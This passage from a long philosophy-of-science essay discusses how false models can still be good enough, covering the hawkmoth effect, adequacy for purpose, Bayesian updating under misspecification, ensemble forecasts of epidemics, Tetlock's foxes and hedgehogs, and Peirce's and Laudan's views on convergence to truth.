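Similar problems arise when people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what turned out to be true. Someone certain that there are nine planets gets the same score as someone certain that there are nine billion, because both gave a probability of 1 to one false answer and 0 to the true one. Philosophers still debate how to combine such scores with truthlikeness. *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence* (Mărginean,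 2026) defends a unified approach.

### Close equations and distant forecasts

Scientists often model change with equations that give a system's next state from its present state. They might hope that if a model's equations are close to the true ones, its forecasts will be close to what happens. In *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Frigg, Bradley and colleagues call this the "closeness-to-goodness link" and argue that it can fail badly when a system is chaotic.

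In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time measures how fast, and is the time a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Frigg and colleagues use the example of fish in a pond, where r is the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. In their model, next week's value is

4r(1 − r).

This equation is called the logistic map. It doubles a small error every week on average, so a starting error of one in a million can grow to cover the pond's whole range in about twenty weeks.

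When nobody can predict a single value, forecasters can give probabilities instead. They run the equation from many starting values that fit their measurements and report how often each outcome occurs. If the equation is right, these probabilities are still a good guide.

Frigg and colleagues asked what happens if the equation is slightly wrong. In their example, the true value for next week is

(1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + (16ε/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³),

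where ε = 0.1. The two equations are easier to compare if u stands for r(1 − r). The model then gives 4u and the truth is 3.92u + 0.32u², so the difference is 0.32u(0.25 − u). This is never more than 0.005, or half a percent of what the pond can hold. Here is what the two equations give for a pond that starts out 20% full:

| Week | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 93% |
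| 4 | 82% | 79% |
| 6 | 97% | 90% |
| 8 | 40% | 93% |

The starting value is exactly right here, so the whole error comes from the equation.

Giving probabilities didn't solve the problem. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values that fitted a measurement of the pond, ran both equations from each, and sorted the results into 32 ranges. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities were similar. After eight weeks, they hardly overlapped, and the model gave high probabilities to values that didn't occur. The researchers repeated this for 2,048 randomly chosen starting points. At eight weeks, the model's probabilities roughly matched the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as far off as in the first example.

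Even the four-week forecasts could be costly. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that uses them to take bets on the pond. If the model gives an outcome a 1% chance, a winning £1 bet on it pays £100. If the true chance is 2%, the casino pays out £2 on average for every £1 it takes. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and know no more about the pond than the casino does. Each always bets a tenth of their money on outcomes whose stated probability is in a fixed range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. In one simulation of 2,500 rounds, two went broke and the other seven made at least ten times their money. The researchers then simulated 2,048 casinos with £1 million each. Most went bust within a few rounds, and the last closed after 40.

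Much of this is ordinary chaos. The wrong equation introduces a new error every week, and an error of 0.005 that doubles weekly reaches 0.64 after seven weeks. A forecaster who knew the size of these errors could allow for them with something like the discrepancy terms described earlier, which would make the forecasts vaguer. But Frigg and colleagues think forecasters have no remedy for a wrong equation that works as well as probabilities do for an uncertain start. They also stress that an uninformative forecast fails differently from a misleading one. In this example, the two sets of probabilities became more alike again by weeks 16 and 32 because both had spread out towards the pond's long-run pattern.

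### The hawkmoth dispute

The butterfly effect is the sensitivity of chaotic systems to their starting state. Erica Thompson coined the name "hawkmoth effect" in 2013 for a similar sensitivity to errors in a model's equations. Frigg and colleagues claimed that this effect is widespread. They argued that if a model is nonlinear, meaning its outputs aren't simply proportional to its inputs, even the slightest error in its equations damages its ability to give probabilities that people can act on. They supported this with theorems about structural stability but acknowledged that they had only plausibility arguments for the last step. They wanted modellers to have to show that their models are stable before using them to make predictions.

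Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that structural instability is not the counterpart of chaos. A system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact, so that someone could stretch a diagram of the old behaviour into a diagram of the new without tearing it. One exception among the nearby equations, however unusual, makes the system unstable. Chaos is a much stronger condition because it requires almost every nearby starting state to lead quickly to a distant one. A change to the equations can also alter the pattern while hardly changing where the system goes. The solar system isn't structurally stable, but astronomers still predict the planets' positions very well.

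The theorems don't show that instability is common either. Frigg and colleagues cite a 1966 result by the mathematician Stephen Smale, which implies that some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. Nabergall and colleagues point out that such results don't show how likely a system is to be unstable. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number, for example, but a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certain not to be a fraction. The pond also isn't an example of structural instability by the usual definition, which covers only equations that can run backwards. The logistic map can't run backwards, because 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

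Nabergall and colleagues also proved two theorems about the test Frigg and colleagues used to judge how close two models are, which was the largest error after one step. The first says roughly that any change to a model's equation can be scaled down until the one-step error is below any chosen limit. So every model has others that are close to it by this test but soon diverge from it, as well as some that stay close for ever. Finding one that diverges is therefore unsurprising, and gives no reason to expect the errors in real models to be like it.

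Their second theorem says that a polynomial can have large coefficients and still be almost zero everywhere between 0 and 1. In the pond example, the difference between the equations is

0.08r − 0.4r² + 0.64r³ − 0.32r⁴,

which never exceeds 0.005 in that range, although one coefficient is 0.64. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that the change to the equation was large and only looked small. This is less convincing, because a pond can't be less than empty or more than full. Within the range that matters, even the slopes of the two curves differ by at most 0.08, while the slopes themselves reach 4. By most ordinary standards the model is close to the truth, and it still fails within eight weeks. The first theorem is the better reply, because it concerns how typical the example is.

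Nabergall and colleagues accept that a model's structure sometimes matters more than its starting state. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the United States in 2012, a European model predicted very accurately that it would come ashore near New York, while an American one predicted that it would head out to sea. But they report that in modellers' experience most small changes to weather and climate models make little difference, and they conclude that people have to examine the evidence case by case. In an earlier draft, *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg add that climate projections are about long-run averages, so they are not supposed to depend on the starting state the way weather forecasts do.

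In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that these criticisms fail. They describe their position as the conditional claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error puts limits in principle on its probability forecasts. This is narrower than the 2014 claim about the slightest error in any nonlinear model. It also leaves open how soon the forecasts will fail, which their users need to know.

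Neither side has shown how often small structural errors ruin forecasts. The pond example shows that they can, so a model that is close to the true equations may still not be good enough. Whether it is good enough also depends on how its forecasts are used, not only on how far ahead they stay close. The four-week forecasts would have been fine for deciding how much fish food to order, but they bankrupted the casino because it had to pay for every small error in the probabilities.

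### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that people should judge models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes, and defines adequacy in two ways:

- A model is adequate on a particular occasion if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

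A stopped clock is adequate in the first sense for someone who happens to look at it at the right minute, but not in the second sense, which requires reliability.

A type of use includes the users, their method and their circumstances. In one of Parker's examples, the purpose is to predict whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level at certain places on the coast within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, they follow a set procedure, and their computers have power. A model that is adequate for them might not be adequate for someone who estimates the starting conditions from less data.

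A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with how well it represents its target. A delicate physical model may be useless for teaching in a room that vibrates. An equation may be too complicated for its users to find the explanation it contains. A simplified model may amplify the errors that one method introduces into the starting data, but work well with another method.

Speed matters as well. Parker describes a model that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to the end of the century. They needed to try out many policies within a five-year planning programme, so a more accurate model that took weeks to run would have been less useful than their fast one. They also valued the model's transparency, which helped them explore the options with the people affected.

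People also interpret errors differently when they judge a model's adequacy rather than its accuracy. An evaluator can check accuracy one part at a time, but a large error in one part may not matter if an error elsewhere cancels it or if users correct for it afterwards. A modeller may also deliberately leave out a known process to find out how much difference it makes. But people who rely on errors cancelling should be careful about using the model under new conditions, where the errors may not cancel.

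People can rank false models by their adequacy, or how well each one achieves a purpose, but the ranking can differ from one purpose to another. In O'Hagan's heating example, new data made the model better for predicting the peak temperature but worse for estimating the heating rate. So people who say that repeated revision improves a model have to say for what purpose.

Often nobody can tell whether a model is adequate. Climate models, for example, predict decades ahead for several possible levels of emissions, at most one of which will occur. The philosopher Joel Katzav has suggested asking only whether such models reveal real possibilities, roughly outcomes that people have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve.

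A different problem arises when people make something without knowing what others will use it for. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, apply the same standard to data, which they regard as representations that should be judged by their fitness for particular purposes. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, objects that this may be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who use it didn't make it, and gives an example from computer analysis of microbiomes, the communities of microbes that live in places such as the human gut. The difficulty could arise because a laboratory that publishes its data can't foresee every question later researchers will ask, and those researchers may not know which choices the laboratory made when it cleaned the data.

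Parker's account allows a partial answer. Evaluators may first find out how accurate a model is in various respects, so that they or others can judge later what it is good for. A laboratory can do the same with its data by publishing error rates and describing its methods. But the laboratory is then describing accuracy without reference to any purpose, which suggests that judging adequacy can't entirely replace judging accuracy.

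### Whether usefulness depends on truth

Critics can argue that calling a model good enough relies on the idea of truth without saying so. Forecasters who use a model that is adequate for predicting dangerous seas will nearly always give true answers about whether the water will pass the danger level. In another of Parker's examples, a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. By Parker's definition, the model is adequate on that occasion only if the scientist reaches the correct conclusion.

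The claim that a model is adequate is itself either true or false. Saying that the claim is merely useful to believe doesn't avoid the question of truth, because we can then ask whether believing it really is useful. Anyone who gives the same kind of answer again will face the same question, and must either claim at some point that something is true or go on answering forever.

People sometimes succeed because of a false belief. A walker who wrongly thinks that every mushroom in the wood is poisonous will never be poisoned by one. But the same belief could be disastrous if the walker got lost and had nothing else to eat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, true beliefs "will generally do a better job" of helping people get what they want.

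So the critics are right that "good enough" depends on truth, but that doesn't mean it depends on one true model. People who use models need true answers to particular questions, such as whether the sea will rise more than two metres above its usual level at the harbour tonight. Several models may give the right answer, each of them false in other ways, and people can check it by looking at the harbour wall. Parker imagines two scientists who want to know whether a new drug relieves certain symptoms better than an existing one. One tests it on animals, and the other simulates how its molecules bind to molecules in the body. Both may reach the right answer, even though their models have very little in common. Such answers can also outlast the models that gave them, as the astronomers' conclusions about Neptune outlasted Newton's law.

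A monist could respond that a model's reliability needs an explanation. One correct answer may be luck, but a model that works on many coasts and in many storms has probably got something right about wind and water. Parker, discussing models of the sea in storms, suggests that the wider the range of conditions in which people can rely on a model, the more of its target it probably represents accurately. This is a good reason to expect useful models to be partly accurate, but it leaves open whether only one model could be.

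People also need some way to know that a model is close enough to the truth. The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that scientists can gain knowledge from a false theory, because the statement that the theory is approximately true to a certain degree can be fully true. Dellsén and Norton object in *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem* that scientists rarely hold beliefs of this kind. The physicists who moved from Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom to Niels Bohr's, for instance, would have needed a concept of approximate truth precise enough to separate the two, and a reliable way to apply it. It would be easier to know only that Bohr's model was closer to the truth, but Dellsén and Norton point out that a theory can be closer to the truth than its predecessor and still be too far from it to rely on.

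They allow an exception for cases where scientists estimate a quantity within ever smaller margins of error, as they did with the speed of light. Claims about adequacy are often more like this exception. Forecasters can check a claim such as "The forecast was within half a metre on 95 of the last 100 nights" by keeping records, without knowing how close the whole model is to the truth.

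## Choosing one model or combining several

People who keep records of several models' forecasts can rely on the model with the best record or combine all the forecasts. If every model is false, combining looks safer, because anyone who relies on one model also accepts its errors. Mathematicians can prove when combining is safer in simple cases, but in harder cases the best evidence comes from forecasting contests.

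### Learning when every candidate is false

After each observation, a Bayesian learner multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave that observation. If all the models being considered are false, the learner can still become as confident in one of them as if it were true.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only models on the list say 50% and 75%. The odds start out equal. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 50% model by 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.25, or 2. After 300 tosses, 180 of them heads, the odds in favour of the 50% model are

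(2/3)¹⁸⁰ × 2¹²⁰ ≈ 27,000 to 1,

although that model is false.

The evidence has also made the forecasts worse. A forecaster who weights each model by its probability first gives heads a 62.5% chance, which is 2.5 points too high. After 300 tosses, the forecaster gives heads almost exactly 50%, which is ten points too low. Revising more often wouldn't help, since the forecaster already revises after every toss.

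Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general. Under certain conditions, belief gathers on the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. To find a model's divergence, take the logarithm of the probability that the truth gives to each observation, subtract the logarithm of the probability that the model gives, and average the result over what actually happens. For a coin whose true chance of heads is p and a model that says q, the divergence is

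p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This comes to 0.020 for the 50% model and 0.054 for the 75% model. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.034, to the logarithm of the odds. Over 300 tosses the total is 10.2, which again means odds of about 27,000 to 1. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* for models too flexible to describe with a fixed number of parameters.

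Berk also showed that belief may never settle. For example, the chance of heads might be 25% in one model and 75% in the other when the coin is fair, so that neither model is closer to the truth. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the 75% model by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If 55 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the odds are 59,049 to 1 in favour of the 75% model, and if 45 are heads, they are 59,049 to 1 against it. If the tosses continue indefinitely, the forecaster will keep swinging between near-certainty in one false model and near-certainty in the other.

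In Box's distinction between estimation and criticism, Bayesian updating is a kind of estimation, because it shifts belief among the models on the list. Criticism would have revealed a problem with the first coin, because a fair coin gives 180 or more heads in 300 tosses only about once in 3,000 tries. The forecaster could then have added a new model to the list.

### Weights that predict well

Even without a new model, the forecaster could do better by giving the 50% model a weight of 60% and the 75% model a weight of 40%. The combined forecast is

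0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 75% = 60%,

which is exactly right.

Stacking is a way to find such weights. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, extended it from forecasts of single numbers to forecasts of probabilities. They leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability each model gives to the missing observation. They repeat this for every observation, then choose the weights for which the combined model gives the left-out observations the highest average log probability. Stacking therefore weights models by how well their combination predicts, whereas Bayesian updating weights each model by how likely it is to be the true one. For the coin, stacking gives the 60/40 weights.

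In one of their tests, the data came from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidates were bell curves of the same width centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data accumulated, averaging by posterior probability (the probability of each model given the data) put all its weight on the curve centred on 3. Stacking kept a mixture and predicted better except in very small samples, but it still couldn't reproduce the true curve. A 60/40 mixture of the curves centred on 3 and 4, for example, has the right average but is too spread out. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, a 2018 comment, also points out that a weighted mixture can't recover the true distribution if the data arose in some other way.

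Averaging by posterior probability has two further weaknesses. A model gains weight if someone adds copies of it to the list. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the curve centred on 4, posterior averaging got worse, while stacking stayed the same. The weights also depend on how uncertain people say they are about a model's parameters before they see the data. If a parameter probably lies between −1 and 1, widening its initial spread from 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the fit, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 100.

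When a true model is on the list, however, posterior averaging can be much better than stacking. Suppose the coin is fair, the two models still put the chance of heads at 50% and 75%, and 55 of 100 tosses happen to be heads, which is common with a fair coin. Stacking fits the chance excess of heads and predicts 55%. Posterior averaging gives odds of about 7,300 to 1 in favour of the 50% model, so its forecast is almost exactly 50%. In theory, posterior averaging is the best method if the list contains the truth and the initial assumptions are right. But in a test where the true model was on the list, Yao and colleagues found that posterior averaging did worse than stacking, even in large samples, because of the initial assumptions about parameters.

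Yao and colleagues would rather build one larger model that includes the candidates as special cases than combine the candidates. They recommend stacking because building such a model can take a lot of thought and computing. For the coin, the larger model would let the chance of heads be any number, and updating would then converge on 60%.

### Why averages do well

Part of the success of averaging is simple arithmetic. For any set of forecasts of a single number,

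squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

Suppose two models forecast 80 and 130 hospital admissions, and 100 patients are admitted. The models' squared errors are 400 and 900, which average 650. The average forecast is 105, and each model's forecast is 25 away from it. The squared error of the average forecast is therefore 650 − 25² = 650 − 625 = 25.

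The last term can't be negative, so by this measure an average is never worse than its members are on average. But it may not beat the best member when the members err in the same direction. If the forecasts were 110 and 130, their average of 120 would be worse than 110.

Averaging more models reduces only the errors they don't share. If each model's squared error is 100 on average, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of N models has an expected squared error of 50 + 50/N. Going from one model to four reduces this from 100 to 62.5, but even infinitely many models would reduce it only to 50.

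### Epidemic forecasts

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams and combined them into an ensemble every week. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks. The models included the ensemble and a simple baseline centred on the previous week's number of deaths.

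The ensemble had the lowest error, 39% below the baseline's, and the next two models had errors 37% and 36% below it. Using one of the best single models would therefore have been almost as accurate, but nobody knew in April 2020 which those would be, and nine models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and the only one to beat the baseline in every location. Combining models doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a model named epiforecasts-ensemble1 had the largest error, more than three times the baseline's.

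A model's past rank can be a poor guide to its next one. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes a flu model that ranked 24th out of 27 by average absolute error in the 2023–24 US forecasting season and first out of 36 the next season. Its developers had revised it in the meantime, so someone who had dropped it because of its record would have missed the improvement.

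Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used forecasts from five European countries to test how many models an ensemble needs. The largest gains usually came from going from two models to four, much as one would expect if the models share some of their errors. Using only the models that had done best over the previous four weeks, reselected at each date, gave no clear advantage over using them all. Mixing different types of model, such as statistical ones and ones that represent how a disease spreads, gave no clear advantage either. This counts against the idea that ensembles succeed because each type of model captures a different part of the truth, though there were few single-type ensembles to compare.

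Choosing how to combine models raises much the same difficulty as choosing a model. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, compared the plain median of US flu forecasts with ensembles that gave more weight to models with good recent records. These are some of their results for national hospital admissions, with the error of the plain median set at 1:

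| Method | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted median, based on 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, based on 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.78 |

At least one weighted ensemble beat the plain median each season, but no single method did so every time. The weighted mean that did best in 2024–25 had done far worse than the baseline two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the plain median may be the better choice until a weighted method does well more consistently.

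### When combining fails

Shared errors were a serious problem in the pandemic. Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and the ensemble did the same. The ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time during some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, when hospitals most needed good forecasts.

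Combining forecasts can also be pointless when one is clearly better. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared the US flu ensemble with markets where people bet on the number of hospital admissions. Across 16 weekly markets, the best combination of the two gave the markets zero weight. Since the ensemble already combines several models, this is evidence only against adding a poor source.

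Single programs have beaten an ensemble too. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that 14 strategies written with the system predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the official US ensemble. The test was retrospective and covered only three weeks. Ten of the 14 strategies recombined existing methods, which is closer to what Yao and colleagues would ideally do because it combines the ideas inside the models instead of averaging their results.

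### Foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared people who rely on one big idea with people who draw on many small ones, calling them hedgehogs and foxes after the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe the study, in which about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. Hedgehogs applied one analytical tool to many subjects and were unusually confident. Foxes used many tools and often changed direction in the middle of an explanation. Foxes did modestly better than random guessing, and hedgehogs did worse.

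*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book on the study, reports that foxes were also better at changing their minds. When a result surprised them, they changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayesian updating required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. But nobody assigned the experts to a style of thinking, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Formal statistical models did better than both groups.

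The hedgehogs did much better as a group. According to Collins, the average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat only about 70% of individual foxes. The hedgehogs held different big ideas, so many of their extreme errors cancelled out. A group can therefore benefit from combining ideas even if each member holds only one. A scientific community might do well if each member stubbornly pursued a single theory, as long as someone else averaged the results.

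Considering more possibilities can also do harm. Tetlock asked some experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. After the experts adjusted them to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

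### Small and frequent updates

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied how 515 volunteers revised their forecasts on up to 481 questions about world events between 2011 and 2015. They measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that the same forecasts didn't determine both. They measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score in which 0 is perfect and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

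| Usual updates | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |

Atanasov and colleagues warn that telling people to make smaller updates to their forecasts would probably not help. They recalculated the forecasts as if everyone had made smaller changes. For example, someone who had moved from 25% to 45% would have moved only to 39%. The smaller changes made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, and most people would have done slightly better with larger updates. People who made small updates were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct.

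The evidence for frequent revision is stronger. Forecasters who updated often started out no more accurate than others but ended up much more accurate. They also followed more links to news stories, so the benefit may have come from the information rather than the revising. Entering the same forecast again was associated with lower accuracy. The link between frequency and accuracy was notably weaker among the top forecasters, who already made about five forecasts per question.

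Atanasov and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave an hour's training to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random. The training made them roughly 8–10% more accurate. Trained forecasters also made updates that were 12% smaller, and a statistical analysis attributed 29% of the improvement in accuracy to these smaller updates. But the training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, which would both improve their first forecasts and shrink their later updates.

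Picking good forecasters seems to work better than picking good epidemic models. Atanasov (2023) cites evidence that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts, whereas Becker and colleagues found no clear benefit from selecting the models that had recently performed best. This may be because people's skill was fairly stable, while the ranking of epidemic models changed a great deal from week to week and place to place. In the 2020 study, people's accuracy on one half of the questions correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other half.

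### Good forecasts and right models

Combining models usually beats picking one when nobody knows which is best. This can happen even when one right model exists. In simulations by Yao and colleagues, the data came from one exact model that the researchers had written down, and combining false candidates still beat choosing one of them. Someone who believes in one right model should therefore expect combinations to do well whenever that model is not among the candidates. But a single model can also succeed without being right, as astronomers learned from Newton's law of gravity.

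Even perfect forecasts can leave open whether the models in a mixture describe anything real. Suppose the 60/40 mixture predicts a long series of coin tosses as well as anything could. There may be a single bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, in which case neither of the two models describes a real coin. Or a machine may pick a coin at random before each toss, with a 60% chance of a fair coin and a 40% chance of one that lands heads 75% of the time. No record of the tosses could distinguish these cases. But if someone took the fair coin out of the machine, heads would come up 75% of the time, and a forecaster who knew only the record could not predict that.

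The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs on similar grounds in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). Cochrane accepts that economists who understand the structure of an economy forecast it no better than people who use simple correlations. But economists mostly want to know what would happen if a government changed a policy, and Cochrane thinks a few firm principles, such as supply and demand, answer such questions better than a mixture of perspectives. His main example is Milton Friedman's warning in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Friedman was right, but Cochrane chose the example after the outcome was known. In a reply, *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the economist Robin Hanson complained that hedgehogs can keep claiming to be more accurate because hardly anyone funds contests large enough to test them.

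Cochrane's distinction holds even if he is wrong about hedgehogs. Of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, seven explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change, while others assumed that current trends would continue. Averaging the models' forecasts may give a good estimate of next month's deaths, but a health official can't use that average to work out how many of those deaths closing the schools would prevent.

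## The case that inquiry converges on one right model

A health official who wants to know what closing the schools would do needs a model of how the disease really spreads. Monists think there is one correct account of that process, as of every other process in nature, and that the aim of inquiry should be to find it. Some also expect inquiry to reach it, or to come as close to it as anyone could wish, and a few expect people to recognise it when they get there. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

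The claim that a correct account exists is the easiest to defend. True statements can't contradict one another, so a collection of every true statement about a lake in a given language would be consistent. It would contain no errors and leave out nothing about the lake that the language can express. If each statement were dated, the collection would never need revising. A pluralist could accept this and still deny that the collection is a single account of the lake, because the truths about its currents, fish and chemistry might be as unconnected as the entries in a telephone book. Monists therefore tend to rely on the history of inquiry, in which people who began with very different views have often come to agree.

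### Peirce's great hope

Peirce was a fallibilist, but he also believed that inquiry converges. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he described scientists measuring the speed of light in different ways. One watches the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, another uses the physicist Hippolyte Fizeau's method, and others compare electrical measurements. Their results differ at first but converge as they refine their methods. Peirce expected the same of every question with a clear meaning, and explained truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

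Peirce allowed that human perversity might postpone agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary belief for as long as the human race lasts. But he thought that if another species later took up the inquiry and carried it far enough, it would still arrive at the true opinion. He was therefore describing where investigation would lead if people pursued it properly, not predicting what they will believe.

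If truth is whatever inquiry ends in, then inquiry trivially ends in truth. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, thinks that Peirce was a realist, for whom truth doesn't depend on what anyone comes to believe, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* describes his notion of truth as idealist. On either reading, it is a substantial claim that people who start from different places will end up agreeing.

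Peirce also considered facts that seem lost for good, such as the contents of vanished ancient books. He thought it unphilosophical to suppose that any clear question would defeat investigation for ever, and pointed out that few people had expected to learn what the stars are made of. Predictions of permanent ignorance have a poor record. In 1823 two chemists declared it almost certain that nobody would ever find the colouring matter of blood. Forty years later others had isolated haemoglobin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. But chemists could always get more blood, and it is hard to see what experiment could recover the text of a book whose only copy burned two thousand years ago. When the evidence is gone, Peirce's own description of his view as a "great hope" seems right.

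### What a guarantee of convergence promises

Peirce justified induction by saying that people who persist with it must eventually correct any error it leads them into. Lin works out what "must" could mean, using the question of whether all ravens are black. An investigator looks at ravens one by one, and after each may answer yes or no, or suspend judgement. The investigator assumes that if some ravens aren't black, one of them will eventually turn up.

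The best guarantee would be a fixed number of ravens after which the method gives the right answer in every possible world. Mathematicians call this uniform convergence, and no method can achieve it. However many black ravens the investigator has seen, all ravens could be black or the next one could be white.

Pointwise convergence is weaker because, although in every possible world there is some number of ravens after which the method is right for good, that number varies from world to world. An investigator can achieve this by answering yes until a non-black raven appears and no from then on. If the first non-black raven is the ten-thousandth, the answer is right from that moment, and the investigator knows it. If all ravens are black, the answer is right from the start, but the investigator never finds out for certain.

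Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that a long-run guarantee gives no guidance about what to believe now. Asked whether all ravens are black, an investigator could perversely answer no after seeing 100 black ravens, return to the ordinary method later, and still converge. Lin replies, developing an idea of Hilary Putnam's, by also requiring that a method never give up the right answer once it has it. If all ravens are black, a method that answers no after 100 black ravens must later switch to yes to converge, say after 500. But if the first 500 ravens are black and the next is white, that method had the right answer after 100 ravens and had given it up by 500. The added requirement therefore rules out answering no while every raven so far has been black, from the first raven onwards.

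In other problems, investigators can expect only an approximate answer. Peirce studied an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. No number of draws guarantees the exact proportion, but the proportion in a large sample is very likely to be close, and investigators can calculate how close. If they put each ball back before drawing the next, about 9,600 draws give at least a 95% chance of being within one percentage point, whatever the true proportion is.

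The urn is an easy case because everyone knows what the possible answers are. Lin's guarantees all assume a fixed list of hypotheses that includes the true one. If the true one is missing, a method can converge on a falsehood, as happened to the Bayesian forecaster who had to choose between a 50% coin and a 75% coin. A physicist looking for the laws of nature has no complete list. Peirce also thought the laws of nature evolve, so they may change while scientists look for them. The theorems show that some methods would reach the truth under certain assumptions, but they leave open whether science as a whole meets those assumptions.

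Lin points out that people who want only useful models need convergence too. Machine learning theorists, for example, look for methods that will probably converge on the most accurate predictor in a given list.

### Success as a sign of truth

Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true, including what they imply about things nobody can see. In 1975 Putnam argued that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Pluralists can be realists too, so his argument does not establish monism. But monists need something like it to show that theories are getting closer to the truth and not merely becoming more useful.

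The argument is most persuasive when a theory leads to a prediction that nobody would otherwise have expected. In the early nineteenth century, the French physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel developed a wave theory of light, which implied that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves from all round the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Experimenters looked for the spot and found it. It is hard to believe that a theory with nothing right in it could have predicted this.

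Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, used the same example against the realists. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an invisible medium filling all space, but physicists no longer believe that the ether exists. Laudan listed a dozen theories that had been successful although their central terms, according to current science, referred to nothing. They included the phlogiston theory of chemistry and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. He guessed that there had been about six such theories for every highly successful one whose terms did refer to something real. He also gave examples of theories that were about real things and still failed, such as the atomic theory of chemistry, which did so badly in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it.

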